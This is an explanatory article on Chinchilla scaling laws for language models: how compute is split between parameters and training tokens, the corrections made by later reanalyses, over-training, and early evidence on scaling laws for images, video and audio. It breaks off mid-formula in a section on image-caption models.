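# Chinchilla scaling laws and whether they hold when images, video and audio are added to training

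## What a scaling law measures, and what it would mean for one to hold

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a machine-learning model will do on its training task, given the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing power used for training. Researchers find such a law by training many small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending the curve to models that would cost far more to train. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known example, the Chinchilla law, which describes how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. They derived it from experiments on text alone. Developers now train many of their leading models on images, video and sound as well, and researchers disagree about how much of the law still applies.

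### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training. N is the number of parameters. Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Understand and count tokens*, Google's guide for users of its Gemini models, equates a token to about four characters and 100 tokens to 60 to 80 English words. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, and C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

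Training compute (C, measured in FLOP) is roughly six times the number of parameters (N) multiplied by the number of training tokens (D), or C ≈ 6ND. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives this by counting operations. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. If compute is fixed, a developer who doubles the parameters has to halve the tokens.

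The shortcut leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the input, which Kaplan and colleagues judged small for the models they studied. Researchers also count N differently. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, while the Chinchilla team counted every parameter. This difference is central to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024).

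### Loss and the power law

Training reduces a number called the loss. For text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over many positions. The loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Kaplan's team used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent on the correct token, and a loss of 2 nats to about 14 percent.

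When neither data nor compute was the bottleneck, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss was proportional to N raised to the power −0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling of N therefore multiplied the loss by about 0.95. This relation is a power law, and it forms a straight line on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. The slope of the line is the exponent. Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters by this formula.

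The loss cannot keep falling towards zero along a straight line, because no model could predict the next word of a text with certainty every time. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues therefore wrote the loss as a constant plus a power law. The constant, which later papers call E, is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. On logarithmic axes, the total loss flattens as it approaches E, but the loss minus E follows a straight line.

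The curve that Henighan's team fitted to short video clips has a floor of 1.01 nats per token and an exponent of 0.24. At 3.7 million parameters, it gives a loss of 1.34 nats, which is 0.33 above the floor. At 37 million parameters the excess falls to 0.19 and the loss to 1.20, and at 370 million they fall to 0.11 and 1.12. Each tenfold increase removes about 42 percent of the excess, so the excess plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. But the first increase lowers the loss by 0.14 nats with about 33 million added parameters, while the second lowers it by only 0.08 with about 333 million.

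Researchers can't observe the floor directly, so they estimate it when they fit the curve. A poor estimate will make a straight line look bent or hide a real bend. For language, Henighan's team could not get a meaningful estimate even from the largest models of the time.

### How images, video and sound become tokens

An image contains no text to split into tokens, so researchers have to choose a unit. One method is to divide the image into square patches and use a simple layer to turn each patch's colour values into a list of numbers as long as the one that represents a text token. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, resized images to 224 by 224 pixels and used patches of 14 by 14, which makes 256 patches per image. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, used patches of 32 by 32, which would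 divide an image of the same size into 49. The other common method is to train a separate network that replaces each region of the image with the nearest entry in a numbered codebook, so the image becomes a string of code numbers, much like text. Henighan's team encoded the same 64-by-64-pixel images in two such ways, as 256 tokens or as 1,024. When they used raw pixels instead, with a token for each red, green and blue value, an image of only 32 by 32 pixels took 3,072 tokens.

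Researchers usually treat video as a series of images, so its token count depends on how many frames they keep per second and how many tokens each frame takes. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) kept one frame per second and encoded each frame separately. Google's *Media resolution* guide for Gemini 3 and 4 lists 70 or 280 tokens for a video frame and 280 to 2,240 for a still image. These figures apply to what users submit, and training may use others.

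A network called a neural codec converts each short slice of a sound recording into code numbers, which serve as tokens. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) used a codec with 12.5 slices per second and eight codes per slice, which gives 100 tokens per second. The words spoken in that second would make about four text tokens. An hour of speech is therefore 360,000 tokens as audio and about 14,400 as a transcript, though the audio tokens also carry the voice and the background noise. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) used a codec with 40 tokens per second, and Google lists 25 for Gemini 3 and 4. The same number of audio tokens can therefore represent amounts of recording that differ by a factor of four.

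Losses are harder to compare than token counts. Even within text, a token that covers more characters is harder to predict, so an equally good model has a higher loss per token when its tokenizer uses longer tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) puts all text tokenizers on one scale by expressing the loss in bits per byte of the original text. This is harder to do for images. In Henighan's study, the fitted floor is 3.99 nats per token when an image is encoded as 256 tokens and 3.07 when it is encoded as 1,024. The finer encoding looks easier per token, but its floor for the whole image is about 3,100 nats, compared with 1,000 for the coarser one, presumably because the extra tokens record more detail.

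All of that assumes that the two losses are the same kind of quantity, and often they are not. Tong and colleagues trained one model with next-token loss for text and a denoising error for images. They mixed random noise into the encoded image and took the squared difference between the model's output and the correct direction from noise to image. The text loss is in nats and the image loss is a squared error, so they share no unit. The team added the two with weights of 3 for images and 1 for text, chosen to keep training stable, so the total means nothing without those weights. Losses on image data can also measure different things in different papers. In Shukor and colleagues' study, the models take images in but produce only text, and the loss on captioned images measures how well the model predicts the text that accompanies a picture. Khandelwal and colleagues had their models predict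 image codes, but their vision loss also includes the text that accompanies the images.

### How one model takes in several kinds of data

Researchers call each kind of data a modality. According to Wu and colleagues, most multimodal models start as finished language models. Developers connect the language model to a vision encoder, a separate network already trained to turn images into useful lists of numbers, and continue training on images and text. This is called late fusion because the main model receives an image only after another network has processed it. In early fusion, the main model receives image patches almost directly, alongside the text tokens.

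Native multimodal training means training one model from scratch on several modalities at once. It works with either kind of fusion, and Shukor and colleagues trained native models of both kinds. In practice, the distinction between native and non-native training isn't always clear. Tong's team trained their main model from scratch but used a pretrained vision encoder, which they kept frozen.

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many interchangeable blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. In Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments, the router picks 2 of 16 experts per token, and one more expert is always on. The largest model they used to fit their law has 8.3 billion parameters, of which about 2.6 billion are active for each token. Compute depends on the active parameters, but N could reasonably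 mean either the total or the active count. Khandelwal's team count all the parameters, while Shukor's and Wu's count only the active ones.

### Four things "hold" can mean

A scaling law summarises measurements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such a law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, since different experimental conditions can give different slopes. Anyone who claims that the Chinchilla law holds for images or audio therefore has to specify what stays the same, and there are four candidates.

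In the least demanding sense, the law holds if its form does, meaning that the loss on the new data still fits a floor plus one power-law term for parameters and one for tokens, whatever the constants. Khandelwal and colleagues use this formula for text, vision and audio, with separate constants for each. This is a fairly low bar, because a formula with five adjustable constants can fit a lot of data, and a proper test would compare it with a rival curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports such a test for one variable at a time, on small models trained to predict random walks through a random network of 8,000 points. For loss as a function of data size, the power law's fitting error was about 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential. But the paper also reports that the combined formula in N and D often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical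 support.

A stronger claim is that the exponents stay the same, which could refer to either of two pairs. The loss exponents, alpha and beta, describe how fast loss falls as parameters and tokens grow. The allocation exponents, a and b, describe how fast the best model size and token count grow with compute. In a Chinchilla-type formula, a equals beta divided by the sum of alpha and beta, so it depends only on their ratio. If alpha and beta are both 0.3, a is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 if both are 0.1, although loss then falls much more slowly. In Henighan's results, the loss exponent for parameters was 0.07 for language and 0.24 for video, yet the best model size grew with compute at nearly the same rate in both. One could therefore say that the law held for dividing compute between parameters and tokens, but not for forecasting loss.

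The best ratio of tokens to parameters is separate from how fast each should grow. Two modalities might both need parameters and tokens to grow in step, while one needs 20 tokens per parameter and the other 100. (If a and b differ, the best ratio changes with the budget, so there is no single figure to compare.) The ratio also depends on the tokenizer. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 text models and varied the average length of a token. At a budget of 10^20 FLOP, the best ratio stayed close to 60 *bytes* per parameter, which is 30 tokens per parameter when a token averages two bytes and 5 when it averages twelve. If the ratio shifts after a developer adds images, the cause may just be how finely the tokenizer divides them. Measuring plain text in bytes corrects for this, but images and sound have no equally convenient unit, because a file's size depends on how heavily it was compressed.

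Extrapolation, where a curve fitted to small runs predicts larger ones, is the sense that matters most for predicting the loss of a future model. Shukor and colleagues fitted their law to models of up to 4 billion active parameters and predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model with an average error of about 0.6 percent. Khandelwal's team predicted three runs outside their fitting data, the largest with 12.6 billion parameters, and 8 of their 9 predictions came within 2.6 percent. The ninth was for the text loss of a finished text model that was then trained further, mostly on images and sound. These are good results, but the predicted models were at most twice the size of the largest ones used for fitting, and Shukor's team leave open whether their law holds for extremely large models.

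Even if a scaling law held in all four senses, it would not show whether a lower loss makes a model more capable. In a small comparison by Shukor and colleagues, the designs with lower loss also had higher average accuracy on questions about images, but they consider the wider link between loss and task performance unresolved.

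## The Chinchilla result on dividing compute between model size and data

Before 2022, researchers who had more compute mostly used it to train larger models, as Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. They found that the best number of parameters grew in proportion to C^0.73, where C is the training compute, and the best number of training tokens in proportion to C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large but train it on only about 1.9 times as many tokens. Because larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that it was most efficient to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off.

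Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, point out that most large models of the time were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens. MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. The number of tokens per parameter fell from 1.7 for GPT-3 to 0.5 for MT-NLG.

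### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 dense language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They suspected that the earlier advice resulted from how Kaplan's team had set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower the rate gradually over a run, and a run that stops while the rate is still high ends with a worse loss than it could have reached. Kaplan's team used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models, so losses measured partway through would understate how well shorter runs could do. At small budgets, a smaller model trained for longer would then seem best, and the best model size would seem to grow faster with the budget than it really does. Hoffmann's team therefore matched the schedule to the length of each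 run.

Hoffmann et al. estimated the best split in three ways. In the first, they trained each size of model four times, with run lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and plotted each run's loss against compute. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its parameter and token counts. These points form the lower envelope of the curves. Power laws fitted to the two counts as functions of compute both had an exponent of 0.50.

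The second method used nine fixed budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Within each budget the team trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that every run used the same compute. A plot of final loss against model size, called an IsoFLOP curve, is U-shaped because models that are too small can't make good use of all their tokens and models that are too large get too few. The team fitted a parabola to each curve, took its minimum as the best model size, and measured how that size grew with the budget. This gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.

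For the third method, the team fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs and used it to calculate the best split, which gave exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data. The three methods' results differ slightly, but all are far from Kaplan's 0.73 and 0.27. If both exponents are 0.5, ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

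The team also repeated the IsoFLOP analysis on two other datasets. The exponent for parameters was 0.50 on web pages and 0.53 on computer code. Code differs from ordinary prose in vocabulary and repetitiveness, so this is some evidence that the rule holds when the data changes, though both datasets are text.

### From the formula to the exponents

The formula in the third method is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^alpha + B/D^beta

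where E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. Hoffmann's team published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, alpha = 0.34 and beta = 0.28.

For a fixed budget, C ≈ 6ND means that D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula leaves only one unknown:

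L(N) = E + A/N^alpha + B × (6N/C)^beta

As N rises, the second term shrinks and the third grows. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Setting it to zero and multiplying through by N gives

alpha × A/N^alpha = beta × B/D^beta

At this point, a 1 percent increase in parameters lowers the second term by as much as the matching cut in tokens raises the third. Solving for N and D gives

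N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

with a = beta/(alpha + beta) and b = alpha/(alpha + beta). The constant G is (alpha × A / (beta × B)) raised to the power 1/(alpha + beta).

The exponent for parameters, a, has beta in its numerator because the two loss terms have to stay in balance. If beta is smaller than alpha, adding tokens reduces the loss slowly, so the token count has to grow faster than the parameter count, which makes b larger than a. A and B don't affect a and b, but they do affect G, and so the best number of tokens per parameter. A fit can therefore get the exponents nearly right and still give a poor ratio, as happened here.

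Gopher's training compute was about 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. If the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², which gives N ≈ 69 billion parameters and D ≈ 1.4 trillion tokens. The first method gives similar values of 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. But the formula with Hoffmann's fitted constants gives about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 tokens per parameter. The team therefore estimated that the best size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and built a model at the upper end partly because their data was limited.

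### Chinchilla against Gopher

That model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used about the same training compute as Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks, it averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4 and scored lower on only four of 62 tasks. It also had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of texts for testing language models. Because it was smaller, Chinchilla also needed less compute to run. These improvements were a gain in algorithmic efficiency and did not require better hardware.

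The comparison did not isolate the effect of the split, however, because Hoffmann's team had also changed the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), the tokenizer and the precision of some stored numbers. In a test on a model of 680 million parameters, the new optimiser and higher precision alone lowered the loss. Some of Chinchilla's advantage may therefore have come from these changes rather than from model size or data. The team also warn that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test passages, so they give less weight to the losses than to MMLU and BIG-bench.

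A smaller experiment had fewer of these problems. At 10^21 FLOP, the optimal model size was about 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan's rule and about 2.9 billion under Hoffmann's. Hoffmann's team trained a model close to each size, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues also note that they had only two comparable training runs at large scale. At their highest compute budgets, the best model size seemed to grow more slowly than a straight line on logarithmic axes would predict, so even models sized by their rule may be too large. They trained for less than one full pass through the data, so they did not test what happens when developers repeat it. They expected a similar trade-off between model size and data in other modalities, which would include images and sound, but did not test this.

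### The faulty third fit

The gap between 20 and 60 tokens per parameter turned out to come from a fitting mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original measurements, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered them from a chart in Hoffmann's paper, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. They fitted the same formula to 240 recovered points and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, alpha = 0.348 and beta = 0.366. The parameter exponent, a, was 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02.

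They found two faults in the original work. First, Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the data points when they should have summed them. The averaged error was so small that further improvements counted as negligible, so the software searching for the best constants stopped too early. Members of Hoffmann's team confirmed this. Second, the original paper gave beta as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849. Because D is so large, this rounding inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

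The early stop also explains why Hoffmann's team gave such a strangely narrow range for a, 0.454 to 0.455. By Besiroglu's estimate, a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

| Estimate | Parameters (a) | Tokens (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.51 |
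| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted formula | 0.51 | 0.49 |

With the corrected constants, the formula gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens for Gopher's compute budget, very close to what DeepMind used for Chinchilla. It also shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Of Gopher's predicted loss above the floor, 0.05 nats come from its limited number of parameters and 0.13 from its limited data. For Chinchilla, the two contributions are nearly equal, at 0.08 and 0.075 nats, and their sum is about 0.03 nats lower.

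The correction strengthens the rule for dividing compute, because all three methods now give consistent results. It gives less support to forecasts of loss. The estimated floor on loss rose from 1.69 to 1.82 nats. At Chinchilla's size, the original formula puts loss about 0.23 nats above the floor and the corrected one about 0.16, which leaves almost a third less room for improvement. The corrected constants are also uncertain. B is estimated at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, and the recovered losses are accurate only to about 0.01 nats.

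### Why Kaplan's answer differed

Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the difference to the embeddings, which Kaplan's team left out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are a small share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a small model's, and Kaplan's models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion.

Pearce and Song approximate a model's total parameter count as N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N excludes the embeddings. A model with 100,000 non-embedding parameters then has about 2.3 million in total, and a model with 10 million has about 20 million. The non-embedding count grows 100-fold between the two, but the total grows only about ninefold. Under the Chinchilla rule, tokens would also grow about ninefold. If embeddings are excluded, as in Kaplan's method, parameters grow 100-fold and compute about 900-fold, so parameters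 grow roughly as compute to the power 0.68. Equal growth in total parameters and tokens therefore looks like much faster growth in model size than in data.

This simplifies Pearce and Song's calculation. In the full version, they find the best model at each level of non-embedding compute, over Kaplan's range of sizes, and get an exponent of 0.74 with Hoffmann's original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. They also trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

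Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result on two text datasets, then made three corrections to the method, after which the result matched Hoffmann's. They counted the computation in the model's last layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. They changed the length of the warmup, an opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from zero. They also tuned the optimiser separately for models of different sizes.

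The warmup matters because it can outlast a small model's ideal training run. Kaplan's team used 3,000 warmup steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 80 million parameters would finish its ideal run before the warmup ended. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, many of Kaplan's runs used models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

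The two explanations overlap, since the last layer and the embeddings both grow with the size of the vocabulary, but they differ on whether counting alone explains why Kaplan's answer was different. Pearce and Song found that changing the training schedule had little effect, but they tested this only on tiny models that read 16 tokens at a time, so Porian's list of three causes is probably the safer account. Hoffmann and colleagues were right about the split, but both teams reject their apparently mistaken view that the learning-rate schedule explains the discrepancy. Porian and colleagues found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential to the Chinchilla result. In Pearce and Song's experiments, moving from Kaplan's schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation implies that it should have fallen.

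### How firm is the figure of 20 tokens per parameter?

The sizes of the models in the Chinchilla study are slightly uncertain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the parameter counts of 50 models from their published dimensions. None matched the count in Hoffmann's paper, with an average gap of 7.4 percent and a maximum of 15.2 percent. A modified formula, which assumes a larger attention component, reproduced 44 of the 50 published counts. Schaeffer's team repeated the fit with all three sets of counts. The best ratio stayed close to 20 training tokens per parameter, and the fitted constants did not change significantly.

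They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio, but it stayed constant across budgets. Adding the same number to every count had a larger effect, because a fixed amount is a large change for a small model and a trivial one for a large model. The fitted alpha ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to rise or fall with the budget. Leaving out embeddings causes a similar error. The study supports the Chinchilla analysis against mistakes in counting, but because it reanalyses the original runs, it can't show whether new data would give the same ratio.

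Other training runs suggest that the ratio varies. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which parameters and tokens again grew roughly in proportion, but the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, found that models trained on 10, 40 or 80 tokens per parameter performed almost as well for their compute as those trained on 20. They suggest that the best ratio may be a range.

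The corrected formula explains this, because it gives an IsoFLOP curve that is very flat near its minimum. At Gopher's budget, halving or doubling the best model size raises the predicted loss by only about 0.005 nats, or 0.25%. Yet the smaller model would train on about 74 tokens per parameter and the larger on about 5. Because the losses are so close, small measurement errors can shift the apparent best ratio a long way, and a developer who misses the best ratio ends up with only a slightly higher loss.

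The flat bottom is also a problem for the parabola method. Under the Chinchilla formula, the valley is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale only if alpha equals beta, so a parabola can slightly misplace the lowest point. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the uncertainty of such estimates, cites Czech and colleagues' work on systematic biases in these fits.

Researchers have also questioned the formula itself. It adds the parameter term and the data term separately, which implies that doubling the tokens lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Kaplan's team had used a formula that puts both quantities inside one bracket, so the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with this kind of coupling. On one large set of training runs, the new formula's errors were about a third of the Chinchilla formula's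 when extrapolating to larger models and less than half when extrapolating to more data, though the two did about equally well at the most distant points. The Chinchilla formula fitted the same runs almost as closely, with an R² of 0.995 against 0.998 (1 would be a perfect fit), so a close fit to existing runs evidently doesn't guarantee the best forecast.

### Why developers now use far more data than the rule advises

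The Chinchilla rule minimises loss for a given *training* budget. A developer who expects many users also has to pay for running the model, and that cost depends on its size. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore reversed the problem. They fixed the loss that the developer wants to reach and minimised the total compute over the model's life:

6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

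The factor for inference is only 2 because inference has no backward pass. The training and inference terms both contain the parameter count N, so heavier use favours a smaller model trained on more tokens to reach the same loss.

If a model will be used lightly after training, the best split between model size and data changes little. The best substitute for a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model that will process 100 billion tokens in use has 6 billion parameters and 1.18 times the training data. For a 30-billion-parameter model that will process 10 trillion tokens, the best substitute has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training data, and it uses 28 percent less total compute.

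The case for small models is stronger when measured in money rather than compute. A model generates text one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's capacity idle. Sardana's team assume that chips run at about 50 percent of capacity during training and 1 percent while generating text. On those assumptions, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model that processes 2 trillion tokens once in use needs 1.3 percent more compute than the model of equal quality that uses the least compute, but it costs 36 percent more than the cheapest model of equal quality.

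Developers had already moved toward training smaller models on more data. Gadre and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, was trained on 290 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B, from 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. Researchers call this over-training. The extra data does not make the model worse, but a larger model trained on less data would have reached a lower loss for the same training compute.

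The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much extra training compute a smaller model needs to match a larger one. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula predicts that a model with about 34 billion parameters, trained on 650 billion tokens, would reach the same loss with less than a fifth of that compute. But the larger model takes over four times as much compute to process each token in use, so the smaller one requires less compute in total once each has processed more than about 11 trillion tokens after training. These figures are only illustrative, since the formula's constants come from DeepMind's models and data, not Meta's.

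The formula may also be too optimistic about such long runs. Sardana's team trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, even for the smallest model at the highest ratio. But a curve fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much the additional data would help. The fitted floor also rose from 0.17 nats with only those shorter runs to 1.45 with all the runs. None of the team's curves fitted the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well.

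Gadre and colleagues had more success. They trained 104 models on up to 640 tokens per parameter and plotted loss above the floor against compute on logarithmic axes, with one line for each ratio of tokens to parameters. The lines were nearly parallel. Over-training raised the loss at a given budget but hardly changed how quickly the loss fell as the budget grew. From five small runs, the largest with 411 million parameters, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7 percent. That model took more than 300 times as much compute as the runs used to predict its loss.

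The two results are compatible. Gadre's team stopped at 640 tokens per parameter, far short of 10,000, and one of their five small runs was heavily over-trained, at 320. Sardana's curves were inaccurate when they were fitted without any heavily over-trained runs. A Chinchilla-type formula is probably reliable for over-trained models if the data used to fit it include some. Applying the 2022 constants at 1,900 tokens per parameter is riskier, because almost all of the runs behind them had fewer than about 100.

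Over-training also limits what a forecaster can infer from compute alone. Someone who knew only that Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and assumed 20 tokens per parameter, would estimate that it had about 77 billion parameters, nearly ten times the true number, and would underestimate its training data by about the same factor.

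## Images, video and sound trained on their own

In 2020, two years before the Chinchilla paper, Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether Kaplan's findings about text also applied to other data. They trained transformers on images, video clips, images paired with captions, and mathematics problems. In each domain, the loss fell smoothly towards a floor, following a power law, and the best model size grew with compute at nearly the same rate as it did for text. Later studies of single modalities mostly confirm the power law, but their results differ on how to divide compute between model size and training data.

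### The 2020 experiments

Henighan's team collected about 100 million pictures from the web. They shrank them to squares of 8, 16 or 32 pixels and fed in the raw colour values, or encoded 64-pixel versions as code numbers. The video dataset had about 700,000 clips, and a program generated the mathematics problems. Every model predicted the next token, and the team fitted the same formula in each domain:

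L(N) = E + (N0/N)^alpha

Here N0 is a constant that sets the scale. They fitted a formula of the same form for compute, then measured how the best model size grew with the compute budget.

| Data | Loss exponent for parameters (alpha) | Growth of best model size with compute (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, from earlier work | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.75 |
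| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Images, 64 × 64, as 256 codes | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Images, 64 × 64, as 1,024 codes | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Images generated from captions | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics | 0.16 | 0.69 |

Images evidently have no single loss exponent. For the same pictures, doubling the parameters removes about 15 percent of the loss above the floor at a resolution of 8 pixels, but only about 9 percent at 32. A forecast of how fast image loss will fall therefore has to specify the resolution and the encoding.

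For an 8-pixel image, the fitted floor is about 600 nats for the whole picture, and the formula puts a billion-parameter model only about 4 nats above it. For a 32-pixel image, the floor is about 6,800 nats, and a model of the same size would still be about 360 nats above it. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor stayed close to a straight line even when it was a tiny part of the total, which is good evidence for the form of the law. Models with only about 10,000 parameters did worse than the trend on video and on larger images. Henighan's team suspected that such small models could not handle inputs of 3,000 or 4,000 tokens.

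Larger models kept improving even after the loss curve had nearly levelled off. When the team retrained the 32-pixel models to classify photographs, the error rate continued to fall with model size well past that point.

### What the study inherited from Kaplan

The exponents relating loss to parameter count do not depend on how compute is divided between model size and data, because Henighan's team trained each model for as long as was practical, on enough data to avoid overfitting, and compared the final losses. The growth rates for the best model size are less certain, because the team used much the same method as Kaplan's. They excluded embeddings from both N and the compute estimate, and they read the best model size from the lower edge of the learning curves, where many of the points come from models that had not finished training.

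*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found an average exponent of about 0.7, which led to nearly the same advice as Kaplan's. It estimated that the number of tokens should grow roughly as N^0.4, where N is model size, and no faster than N^(2/3) even after allowing for error. The Chinchilla rule, that tokens should grow in direct proportion to N, is well outside that margin. The 2020 advice to spend most of a growing budget on larger image and video models therefore rests on a method that gave the wrong answer for text.

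The similarity between the domains is harder to interpret. If the method biased every exponent upwards by about the same amount, the true exponents would be lower but still similar. But the bias may have varied. A model that reads raw pixels needs embeddings for only 256 colour values, far fewer than a text model needs for its vocabulary. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count should therefore distort its size less, although each position in the image also adds an embedding. The corrections that later researchers worked out for text can't be applied to images unchanged.

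Henighan's team had themselves noticed that two of their curves would eventually contradict each other. One gave the best loss for a given amount of compute, and the other gave the best loss a large model could reach with a given number of tokens. For 16-pixel images, the recommended number of tokens grew only as C^0.26, where C is compute. If both curves are extended far enough, the compute curve predicts a lower loss than the token curve allows for that many tokens, so at least one of the trends must stop holding. The team suggested that the balance between model size and data might eventually change. Under a Chinchilla-style split, the number of tokens grows much faster with compute, which would postpone the contradiction or remove it.

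### Image models judged by their mistakes

Many image models do not generate images, so their training loss is a different quantity from Henighan's. Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* that researchers have fitted scaling laws to vision transformers that classify images. Many other models learn from images paired with captions. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) compared two methods of this kind, CLIP and MaMMUT, in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*. In CLIP, one network processes the image and another the caption, and training makes their outputs more similar when the caption belongs to the image and less similar when it doesn't. MaMMUT also trains the model to write the caption.

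The team trained 15 model designs of each type on between 1.28 million and 3.07 billion image-caption pairs. They measured the share of mistakes on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, which the models classified by matching each photograph to the written names of the categories. Their formula was

error = E + A/(C + B)^alpha

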